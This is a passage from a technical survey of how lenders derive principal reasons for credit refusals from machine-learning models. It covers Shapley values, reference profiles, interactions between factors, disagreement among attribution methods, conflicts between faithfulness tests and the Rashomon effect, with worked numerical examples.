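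The lender first groups input features that measure nearly the same thing, such as the number of late accounts and the amount overdue. It then picks an approved reference profile. For every combination of groups, it builds a mixed profile that takes those groups' values from the applicant and the rest from the reference, and runs the model on it. The formula turns these results into a share for each group, and the groups with the largest shares become the principal reasons. With n groups there are 2ⁿ mixed profiles, so five groups need 32 runs. Nair and colleagues considered up to about 20 factors practical, which means roughly a million runs.

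To demonstrate the procedure, Nair and colleagues simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten features each and trained a small neural network to predict default. They constrained the network so that six of the features, including late payments and credit enquiries, could only move the predicted risk in the expected direction. This didn't make the network less accurate. On new cases, it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for an unconstrained network. They argued that every credit model should have such constraints, because a refusal based on an implausible effect has no reasonable explanation.

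Their illustration refused anyone with a default probability above 25%. The reference profile had the 75th-percentile value on every feature and a default probability of only 1.6%. This is how the procedure divided the gap in log-odds between that profile and two refused applicants:

| Group of features | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
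| Credit enquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Late accounts and overdue amounts | 0 | 4.48 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilisation (share of credit limits in use) | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total gap | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The first applicant's principal reasons are a short credit history and recent enquiries, which together make up about 96% of the gap. This is close to the kind of explanation the disclosure rules seem designed to produce, even though the model is a neural network. However, the data were simulated, and only two pairs of features interacted noticeably. The features in each pair belonged to the same group, so grouping hid their interaction.

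Grouping matters more for the second applicant. When Nair and colleagues calculated a share for each of the ten features separately, the two largest were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.85) and the amount overdue (1.71), with length of credit history third at 1.57. A lender that listed the top two would have cited late payment twice and left out length of credit history. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure.

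### A notice that omits the most useful corrections

The procedure can also leave out the factors that it would help an applicant most to correct. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, gave an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency, meaning late payment, adds 3, and recent enquiries add 2.5. If h, u, d and q are each 1 when the problem is present and 0 when it is absent, the model is

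log-odds = base + 4hu + 3d + 2.5q

An applicant with all four problems scores 9.5 above an approved profile with none. Delinquency and enquiries add the same amounts whatever other problems are present, so their shares are 3 and 2.5. A short history adds 4 if high utilisation is already present and nothing otherwise. Utilisation comes before history in half of the 24 orders in which the four problems can be added, so history's share is ½ × 4 = 2. Utilisation's share is also 2, because it adds 4 in the other half.

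The formula gives the same result. The sets that contain utilisation but not history are {u}, {u, d}, {u, q} and {u, d, q}. Their weights are 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which add up to ½.

A lender that gives two reasons would therefore name delinquency and enquiries, which account for 5.5 of the 9.5. But if the applicant could correct only one problem, removing the delinquency would lower her log-odds by 3, while fixing either her history or her utilisation would lower them by 4, because either fix removes the penalty for the pair. Shanklin and colleagues pointed out that if the credit bureau had recorded her utilisation wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

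A cutoff makes the problem more concrete. Suppose she needs a reduction of 3.5 to be approved:

| Problem corrected | Shapley share | In a two-reason notice? | Reduction if corrected alone | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | No | 4 | Yes |
| High utilisation | 2 | No | 4 | Yes |
| Delinquency | 3 | Yes | 3 | No |
| Enquiries | 2.5 | Yes | 2.5 | No |

Fixing either of the two reasons missing from the notice would be enough to reverse the refusal, but fixing only one of the two listed would not. To get approved by following the notice, she would have to deal with both the delinquency and the enquiries, for a reduction of 5.5. Paying down her card would probably be quicker.

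Ranking factors by what each correction would achieve also has a drawback. The four reductions add up to 13.5, more than the whole gap, because the penalty of 4 counts towards both history and utilisation. Shapley values avoid this double counting, which is a good reason to use them if the purpose is to divide up the gap.

This lender could also avoid the problem by giving four reasons instead of two, but with ten or twenty factors even four reasons would leave some out. Or it could treat history and utilisation as one group, which would get a share of 4 and top the list. Nair and colleagues grouped correlated features, but two features can interact strongly without being correlated. A lender would have to look for such pairs separately and then find a name for each that an applicant could understand.

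### When either factor is enough

Suppose the model instead applies the penalty of 4 if the applicant has a short history, high utilisation or both. Correcting only one of her two problems then changes nothing, as with the applicant who had both a bankruptcy and a recent default. Single corrections would therefore show no effect from either factor, although together they added 4 to her log-odds. Shanklin and colleagues raised this case as an objection to relying on single corrections.

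Shapley values handle this better. Whichever problem is added first accounts for the whole penalty and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders again gives each problem 2.

| | Penalty needs both | Either one triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley share of history | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley share of utilisation | 2 | 2 |
| Reduction from correcting one | 4 | 0 |
| Reduction from correcting both | 4 | 4 |

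The shares are identical in the two models, but with the same cutoff, fixing one problem is enough to get the applicant approved in the first model and useless in the second. Neither she nor a lender that looks only at the shares can tell which model applies. A list of single corrections would distinguish the two models, but in the second it would leave out a real cause of the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues concluded that applicants' interest in useful corrections counts against ranking by Shapley value, but they did not propose a replacement.

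### Choosing the approved profile

All of these shares also depend on the reference profile. In the original version of the example, where the penalty needs both factors, the cutoff is 6 above the base level, since the applicant is at 9.5 and needs to lose 3.5. Anyone at 6 or below gets approved, and that includes people with some of the same problems. Here are her shares against four different approved profiles:

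| Problems in the approved profile | Its log-odds above base | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Enquiries | Top two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, enquiries |
| High utilisation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | History, delinquency |
| Short history | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Utilisation, delinquency |
| Delinquency and enquiries | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | History, utilisation |

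In the second row, the applicant and the approved person both have high utilisation, so utilisation can't explain any difference between them, and the short history gets the full 4. The last row reverses the original notice. The approved person there only just passed and has the same delinquency and enquiries as the applicant, so the two differ only in their combination of history and utilisation. The applicant and the model are the same in every row, and each set of shares adds up correctly.

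Nair and colleagues listed several ways to choose a reference profile. Lenders commonly use very favourable values on every feature, though the researchers thought a percentile such as the median was more reasonable. A lender could also use the closest point at which the applicant would have been approved, which would show her the smallest changes she needs to make. That point differs for each applicant, so the lender may struggle to justify it to several customers at once, and it depends on a cutoff that the lender has only estimated from data. Alternatively, the lender could look for the closest approval point while changing only features the applicant can realistically improve.

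Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of comparison group matters. (Sudjianto had also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.) They trained a model made of many decision trees on simulated credit records, then explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. In one version, they picked these people at random from everyone near the cutoff. In the other, they picked those whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant.

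Changing which near-passing applicants were used for comparison changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the comparison group fixed and replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%. In this experiment, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason far more than errors in the model did.

They described one applicant, chosen because the change was especially large. She had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her credit limit. Compared with the random group, delinquency contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76, and revolving credit (her card balance, limit and utilisation together) contributed −0.07. A share can be larger than the whole gap if other shares are negative. People in the random group were also using 53% of their limits on average, but only about half had any delinquency. Everyone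 in the similar group had a delinquency, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with that group, revolving credit contributed the most, 1.14, and delinquency's contribution fell to 0.61.

The age of her credit file made the second-largest contribution when she was compared with the random group, at 0.40, although her oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had built an interaction into the simulation that made older files riskier at high utilisation. A lender could lawfully write only "length of credit history" in her notice, and anyone who read that would assume her history was too short.

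### Correlated inputs

When a lender records the same problem in two input features, the problem's share can be split between them. Suppose the lender in the four-factor example stores delinquency as both a number of late accounts and an overdue amount, and the model adds 1.5 for each. The applicant's total is still 9.5, but delinquency now appears as two separate factors. Both rank below history and utilisation, so delinquency moves from the top of the list to the bottom. Grouping the two records brings its share back to 3.

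Grouping also avoids mixed profiles that no real person could have, such as three late accounts with nothing overdue. Such cases don't appear in the training data, so the model's output for them may be meaningless, but it would still count towards the shares. However, a group can be too broad for a useful notice. Sudjianto and Burakov noted that a large share for revolving credit doesn't show whether the lender should write that the balance was too high, the limit too low or the utilisation too high.

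Another way to avoid impossible profiles is to use the *conditional* version of the Shapley value. It handles missing factors by averaging the model's output over real people who match the applicant on the factors already added, rather than by taking values from a reference profile. However, it can give a share to a factor that the model ignores.

For example, suppose a model adds 2 to the log-odds for a low income and ignores where people live. Half of the applicants have low incomes and live in the north, and the other half have high incomes and live in the south, so the average addition is 1. For a low-income applicant in the north, learning her region first raises the expected addition from 1 to 2, and learning her income then changes nothing. In the other order, the whole increase is attributed to income. The conditional version averages the two orders and gives 0.5 to income and 0.5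 to region. The baseline version, with a high-income southerner as the reference profile, gives 2 to income and nothing to region.

Sundararajan and Najmi found that, for a simple model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten input features, the conditional version gave shares to the seven unused features, while the baseline version gave them zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which an unused feature got as large a share as the correlated feature that the model used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the conditional version agrees with the version that fills in missing factors without regard to the others only when the input features are independent. The features in credit data are far from independent.

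The baseline version is the safer choice under Regulation B, because the reasons must relate to factors "actually scored". A lender that used the conditional version could tell an applicant that her address counted against her when the model did not use it. She might then suspect discrimination where there was none, or waste effort on something irrelevant to the decision.

### What Regulation B settles

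Shanklin and colleagues examined which choices in the Wells Fargo procedure the legal setting justifies. A 2026 amendment to Regulation B removed the effects test for discrimination but left the notice requirements unchanged. Those requirements date from 1976, when Congress wanted to deter discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to help applicants understand where they fell short and correct mistakes.

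Shanklin and colleagues thought the credit setting guides the choice of reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. One of the regulation's own methods compares her with people at or slightly above the passing score. A profile close to the cutoff also serves the notice's educational purpose better, because it shows her what she needed to qualify rather than how she differs from an ideal customer. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but the published illustration used one with a default probability of 1.6%, well below the 25% cutoff.

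This is a persuasive argument about what lenders should do, but the law is less strict. The other method in the official interpretations compares the applicant with all applicants, so a lender that ignores the cutoff can also comply. And "slightly above" the passing score still describes many different applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov used two comparison groups near the cutoff, and the leading reason differed between them in about a third of cases.

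Shanklin and colleagues found no such guidance on interactions between factors. Ranking by Shapley value makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors most responsible for the gap, but the regulation doesn't require that meaning. Lenders don't have to state how much each factor contributed, and the rule against omitting a principal reason includes no method for ranking two factors that acted together. The aim of helping applicants find errors and ways to improve favours naming a factor whose correction alone would reverse the refusal, but correcting one factor isn't enough when either of two would have caused the refusal on its own.

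The "substantially similar" test is also hard to apply to a model with interactions. Both of the regulation's methods start from the applicant's score on each factor. In such a model, those scores exist only after the lender has chosen how to divide joint effects among the factors, so the lender can't use them to check whether it divided the effects correctly.

Although Regulation B doesn't require it, a lender that follows the Wells Fargo procedure could still catch the worst cases without extra computation. The 2ⁿ mixed profiles include every profile in which just one group has changed to the approved value, so the lender already knows which single changes would have reversed the refusal. In the four-factor example, the lender could add to the notice that correcting the utilisation alone would have been enough.

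## Do different attribution methods name the same factors?

Shapley values are one way to divide responsibility for an output among a model's inputs. A lender that applied another standard method to the same model and applicant could get a different list of reasons without making a mistake. Three alternatives are common enough to need explaining.

### What the other methods measure

*LIME* replaces the model with a simple stand-in that only has to work near the applicant. The analyst makes many altered copies of her application, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results. As Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, write it, the stand-in g is the one that minimises

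Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for copy z, π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple. The coefficients of g are the importance scores, which describe how the output varies near this applicant. The analyst has to decide how large a neighborhood to use.

A *gradient* measures how fast the score changes when one input moves very slightly from the applicant's value. SmoothGrad, a variant, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the application. Gradients depend on units, so if the lender records income in thousands of euros instead of single euros, the gradient for income becomes a thousand times larger. Another variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the applicant's value for that input, which cancels the effect of the units.

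*Integrated gradients* start from a reference point, such as an approved profile, and move in a straight line to the applicant, collecting slopes along the way. If x is the applicant and r the reference point, the score for feature j is

(xⱼ − rⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (r + t(x − r)) dt

where t runs from 0 at the reference point to 1 at the applicant. Like Shapley values, these scores add up to the whole gap between the two outputs.

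Suppose a model adds 0.05 to the log-odds of default for each percentage point of the card limit used, up to 60%. It also adds 0.2 for each recent credit enquiry. The applicant uses 80% of her limit and has three recent enquiries. The reference profile has 20% use and no recent enquiries.

| Method | Card use | Enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 per point | 0.2 per enquiry |
| LIME, with copies at 40, 60, 80 and 100% card use, equally weighted | 0.015 per point | 0.2 per enquiry |
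| Integrated gradients | 2.0 in total | 0.6 in total |

Every figure is correct. Paying the card down to 70% would not change the log-odds, which is consistent with the gradient of zero. Paying it down to 20% would lower them by 2. LIME's figure falls in between because some of its copies are below the 60% bend. If the analyst had kept all the copies above 60%, LIME would also have given card use a score of zero.

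### The study that named the problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. By disagreement they meant different top features, a different order of features or a different direction of effect. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

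The researchers turned these answers into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top features that two lists have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that both lists put in the same position. If one method ranks card use first, missed payments second and income third, and another ranks missed payments first, card use second and income third, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is a third.

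They then compared six methods on eight models and four datasets. The methods were LIME, gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which belongs to SHAP, a popular family of tools for estimating Shapley values. The data were criminal records of American defendants (the COMPAS dataset), German loan applications, news articles and photographs. These are some of the results:

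| Data | Methods compared | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Most pairs | Rank agreement, top 11 words | Under 0.1 |
| News articles | Gradient and gradient × input | Feature agreement, top 11 words | 0.61 |
| Photographs, divided into patches | LIME and KernelSHAP | Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Photographs, divided into patches | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank agreement | 0.85 |
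| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation | 0.001 |

On the defendants' records, feature agreement looked better than most of the other measures, but that means little because the dataset has only seven features and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists must share at least three features, and two random lists would agree on 71% on average. On these same records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants.

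Agreement was lower on the German loan data, which has 20 features. The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, though usually no more than they did about a neural network. Logistic regression adds up one term per feature, much like a scorecard, so model complexity can't be the only cause of the disagreement.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them from universities, which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. The most common reasons they gave were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%) and that one explanation fitted their intuition better (32%). Choosing by intuition is unreliable because, if a network relies on something odd, people will pick the explanation that leaves it out. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and five had no way of resolving them.

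### Recent results on credit data

Pratama and Tseng trained a combination of five models on 32,581 loan applications, then ranked its 17 inputs with SHAP and with LIME. The two top-ten lists shared eight inputs, while two random top-ten lists would share about six. The two top-three lists shared only one. LIME ranked owning a home first, and SHAP ranked it eleventh. They used 100 applications for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so sampling may explain some of the difference.

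They also found that four reasons are often too few. The four largest factors accounted for 72% of the total attribution for an average applicant, and it took six to reach 80% for the typical applicant. Income raised the estimated risk for roughly half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest, partly because the effect of a high income depends on the size of the loan.

A past default ranked sixteenth of the combined model's 17 inputs, though it was a leading predictor in a simpler model trained on the same data. The combined model relied instead on the lender's own loan grade, which already reflected past defaults. Pratama and Tseng warned that a refusal notice that omitted the default could be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant about the decision. No choice of attribution method would fix this, because the default had already affected the grade before the model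 ran.

Other recent results are more encouraging. In a case study on German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found consistent support across methods for four factors: having no current account, low savings, loan length and loan size. The methods agreed less about age. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, and LIME both showed higher risk for the youngest applicants and lower risk for several older groups. KernelSHAP also showed higher risk for the youngest applicants, but almost no effect for the older groups.

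Methods can agree and still be wrong, and real credit data don't include correct explanations to check them against. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) therefore generated data from known formulas, trained networks on the data, and compared each method's scores with the formula's. Katakam works at the credit company Credit Karma and was proposing a new method, which did best on most measures. The table gives the four established methods' average rank correlation with the formula's scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

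| Method | Additive formula | Formula made of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.43 |

LIME was the best of the four on the additive formula and by far the worst on interactions, where it gave 63% of the importance to features that the formula did not use. SHAP gave them 50%. The networks may account for part of this error, because they had memorised their training data and may have used some of the irrelevant features.

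Katakam also averaged each method's scores over all customers in a dataset of credit card defaults, removed the top features and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by nearly the same amount whichever method had chosen the features. So the choice of method may matter less for describing a whole system than for explaining one refusal. The test can't show that the methods chose identical features, though, since removing either of two correlated features can lower accuracy by a similar amount.

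### A theorem about what the scores can show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can fail at a basic task. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output at the reference point, or its average output if there are many reference points. A method is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

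The task is to look at the scores and work out how the model responds when one feature changes a little, for instance whether risk rises or falls with income near the applicant's present income. Bilodeau and colleagues made two assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in an interval around the applicant's own, and at least some of the reference data lie outside that interval.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and follow a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

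Under these assumptions, any procedure for guessing from the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models in which risk rises, that the procedure correctly answers "rises". Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for models in which risk falls. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit of what any procedure that uses only the scores can guarantee.

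A model that uses only income illustrates the proof. Suppose the applicant earns 40,000 and the reference profile earns 60,000. Completeness fixes income's score at f(40,000) − f(60,000), however f behaves between those incomes. In one model, the log-odds of default fall steadily from 1 at 40,000 to 0 at 60,000. In another, they rise between 38,000 and 42,000, passing through 1 at 40,000, and then drop to 0 by 60,000. Income's score is 1 in both, but a raise of 1,000 would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that changing a model outside an interval around the applicant's income in this way can combine any behaviour inside the interval with any score.

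This result describes the worst case, and a bank might never train anything like the second model. But the researchers also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and changed features by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

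The theorem undermines some uses of a score more than others. In the example, a score of 1 is exactly right about the whole move from 40,000 to 60,000, so it can still help divide up the gap between an applicant and an approved profile. It is unreliable as advice about the next 1,000 of income. A lender can rule out the second model by constraining its network so that higher income never raises risk, as the Wells Fargo researchers did for some features. The lender then knows the direction without any attribution method, but a small raise could still have no effect, like the first ten points of card use in the earlier example.

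Bilodeau and colleagues recommended deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. A lender, for example, could rerun an application with a slightly higher income, which takes a fraction of a second.

Scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a separate impossibility result for such functions with just one group of correlated features. Scores for groups can succeed on these functions, which is another argument for grouping related inputs before choosing reasons.

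### How much of the disagreement is real?

Sarpong and Commey argue in their 2026 survey that if one method reports a slope and another reports a share of the gap between the actual output and a reference output, there is no reason to expect the same ranking. They traced many disagreements to five choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference point, the path from there to the actual case, how altered copies are generated, and the rule for passing importance back through a network's layers. They think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two explanations is correct until those choices are stated. Methods should at least share an output, a reference point and a rule for altering the inputs before anyone compares them.

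Krishna and colleagues' results fit this well. On the defendants' records, gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, agreed strongly with each other. So did gradient × input and integrated gradients, which both measure contributions. Slope methods disagreed strongly with contribution methods.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, repeated the comparison on those records and found that the methods again disagreed about how features ranked. But apart from the plain slope methods, the methods gave scores for any one feature that tended to rise and fall together from person to person. Their simulations suggest why. They trained a network on data in which one input added its own value, 2 on average, to the outcome. The input's slope was about 1 for everybody. Its contribution averaged about 2 when the reference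 point was zero, and about 0 when the reference point was the average case. Changing the reference point moved all of a feature's scores up or down together, which can change how the features rank for each person.

This explanation is convincing, but it doesn't help a lender much, because a refusal notice depends on that order.

Attribution methods can still conflict when they use the same output and reference point. Suppose a model adds 6um² + u to the log-odds of default, where u is card use and m is the amount of overdue debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are 1 for the applicant and 0 for the reference profile.

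| Method | Card use | Overdue debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The Shapley value splits the joint effect of 6 equally. Integrated gradients give two-thirds of it to overdue debt, because the output is more sensitive to m than to u along the straight line between the two profiles. Both methods are complete and linear, and both sets of scores add up to 7, but the leading reason is different.

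Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, showed that once researchers fix what kind of influence they are measuring, the remaining disagreement between methods comes from interactions and correlations between features. They then looked for ways to divide the data so that both matter less within each part. In a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, for example, the effect of the time of day depends on the type of day, because demand peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on days off. Methods that treat interactions differently disagree about the influence of the time of day across the whole dataset, but much less within each type of day.

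The researchers repeated this with three kinds of model and several pairs of methods. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained.

| Maximum number of regions | Disagreement remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 21–42% |
| 4 | 6–18% |
| 8 | 2–16% |

These large reductions suggest a practical form of disclosure. A company could publish a few lists of main parameters instead of one, each for a stated group of cases. But Herbinger and colleagues noted that the approach works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between a Friday and a Saturday. If the effect of card use changes gradually with income, the company may need so many groups that nobody would read the lists. Herbinger and colleagues also reduced the two sources of disagreement separately, and removing both at once could take more regions.

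A company can also change the model so that attribution methods agree more. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks with an extra penalty whenever gradients and integrated gradients disagreed. On Californian housing data, the two methods' agreement on which of any two features mattered more rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty didn't involve, rose from 56% to 79%. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage points in one example, but still did better than a linear model. The researchers suspected that the penalty made the networks behave more like linear models. If so, the methods agree more because the model is easier to describe, which is good for disclosure.

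### Tests of faithfulness also conflict

The obvious way to settle a dispute between explanations is to test which is more faithful to the model. Shanklin and colleagues compared three established tests:

- *Infidelity* measures how far the scores are from the changes in output that actually occur when someone alters the inputs. Lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* measures how much the output falls when only the named features remain. Lower is better, because it means that those features were nearly enough on their own.
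- *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the output falls when someone removes the named features. Higher is better.

They constructed a model with four features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations of the same output each name two features:

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
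|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one test (in bold), and any two tests rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of changing any one feature, yet features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. Features 3 and 4 have the smallest individual effects, but removing both lowers the output from 20 to 1. The tests conflict because the features interact, even though the model behaves normally in that adding a feature never lowers the output.

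Shanklin and colleagues argued that these tests measure different quantities. A faithful explanation must make a true claim about the model, but a list of two features doesn't specify the claim. It could mean that the output depends on those features or that they would have been enough to produce it. Which claim the list should make depends on how the explanation will be used.

In a credit refusal, sufficiency tests whether the lender would still have refused an applicant who had only the listed problems, and comprehensiveness tests whether it would have approved her without them. Regulation B mentions neither test, but its ban on leaving out a principal reason seems closer to comprehensiveness, because if the notice omitted something important, removing the listed problems would still leave a large part of the risk.

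The same problem affects evaluations of commercial products. In 2023, FinRegLab, an American research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess to test tools for producing refusal notices. Shanklin and colleagues noted that this evaluation used different criteria for assessing the reasons. A tool that does well under one set of criteria could rank lower under another.

### What a company can do with the choice

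A lender with six attribution methods and four defensible reference profiles can choose from up to 24 lists of reasons for each refusal, and the applicant sees only the list it chooses. In the example with 6um² + u, without stating anything false, a lender that preferred to cite card use could adopt the Shapley value, and one that preferred to cite overdue debt could adopt integrated gradients.

This choice matters most when the two sides have opposed interests. An engineer looking for a fault in her own model wants the explanation that exposes it, but a company that expects a complaint has reason to prefer the explanation that is hardest to challenge. Sebastian Bordt and three colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2022 paper, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Post-hoc explanations are produced after a model is finished, and all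 the methods discussed here are of this kind. Shanklin and colleagues cited the paper for the point that ambiguity in these explanations lets providers select ones that are difficult to contest.

A dishonest company could go further and design the model to mislead the tools that explain it. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is well documented that manipulation can produce almost any pattern of attributions while barely changing the predictions. LIME and many versions of SHAP are vulnerable because they run the model on profiles that no real customer could have. The model's behaviour on those profiles affects the attribution scores but not the decisions about real customers. A model could therefore use a factor that the company wants to hide while the standard tools point to harmless ones.

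An auditor who receives only the company's scores may be unable to detect this. An auditor has a much better chance if they can run the model on real applications, changing the suspect factor while keeping the other details plausible. Honest companies could also fix the output, the method and the reference profile before they see any refusals, and record that choice where a regulator can check it. This would stop a company from picking a different method for each awkward case, though it wouldn't prove that the chosen method was right.

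## Would an equally accurate model give different reasons?

A lender can keep the applicant, the attribution method and the reference profile the same and still get different reasons by switching to another model that is just as accurate. This problem is separate from disagreement between methods on one model and from random noise in a method's estimates. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that such noise can substantially change a SHAP explanation from one run to the next on the same trained model.

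### Many good models for the same data

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) observed that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" of the same data with about the same error rate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Many researchers now call it multiplicity. Breiman worried about scientists who draw conclusions from one model because it fits well, when other models fit equally well and support different conclusions.

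Multiplicity is easy to produce with two correlated inputs. Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers, some of whom had a nearly full card or had used it to withdraw cash (a cash advance):

| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Full card and cash advances | 44 | 44 |
| Full card only | 6 | 3 |
| Cash advances only | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |

Four simple rules fit these records equally well:

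| Refuse anyone with | Mistakes in 100 | Reason for an applicant with both problems | What would reverse the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full card | 6 | Card use | Paying down the card |
| Cash advances | 6 | Cash advances | Stopping the advances |
| Either one | 6 | Both equally | Correcting both |
| Both together | 6 | Both equally | Correcting either |

The first two rules give the same answer for 88 of the 100 borrowers, but they use entirely different information. More records wouldn't show which rule is best if borrowers with only one of the problems kept defaulting half the time. A network trained on these records could end up close to any of the four rules, depending on its random starting weights.

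In *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's essay, D'Amour argued that the effect is even stronger in models with many more adjustable numbers. He thought the previous decade had shown that it grows as models become more accurate.

### A comparison across 24 datasets

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction have different explanations. Thackshanaramana trained four models built from decision trees, including XGBoost, and one logistic regression on each of 24 datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields. The comparison covered only test cases that all five models labelled the same way. Five models make ten pairs, so 9,351 explained cases produced 93,510 comparisons.

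For each pair, Thackshanaramana ranked the input features by SHAP score and calculated the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Thackshanaramana counted anything below 0.5 as substantial disagreement, and 35.4% of the pairs fell below it. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features was different, though only 8.0% of pairs had no top-three feature in common.

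The main illustration concerns a defendant whom all five models predicted would reoffend. These are the shares of responsibility in two of them:

| Factor | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 38% | 29% |
| Age | 24% | 42% |
| Seriousness of the charge | 18% | 8% |
| Juvenile felonies | 11% | Not listed |
| Sex | 9% | 16% |
| Race | Not listed | 5% |

Prior convictions and age are the top two factors in both models, but in opposite order. A statement that named two reasons without ranking them would therefore be the same for both. Thackshanaramana reported a rank correlation of 0.30 between the two models, but the published shares give about 0.66 if the unlisted factor comes last in each, which would not count as substantial disagreement.

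Census data on income provide a clearer example. For people to whom XGBoost and logistic regression gave the same label, XGBoost consistently relied most on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied most on education, sex and age. Someone checking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign only in the logistic regression list. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the relationship feature has categories such as "husband" and "wife" and so partly records sex.

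### Same label, different function

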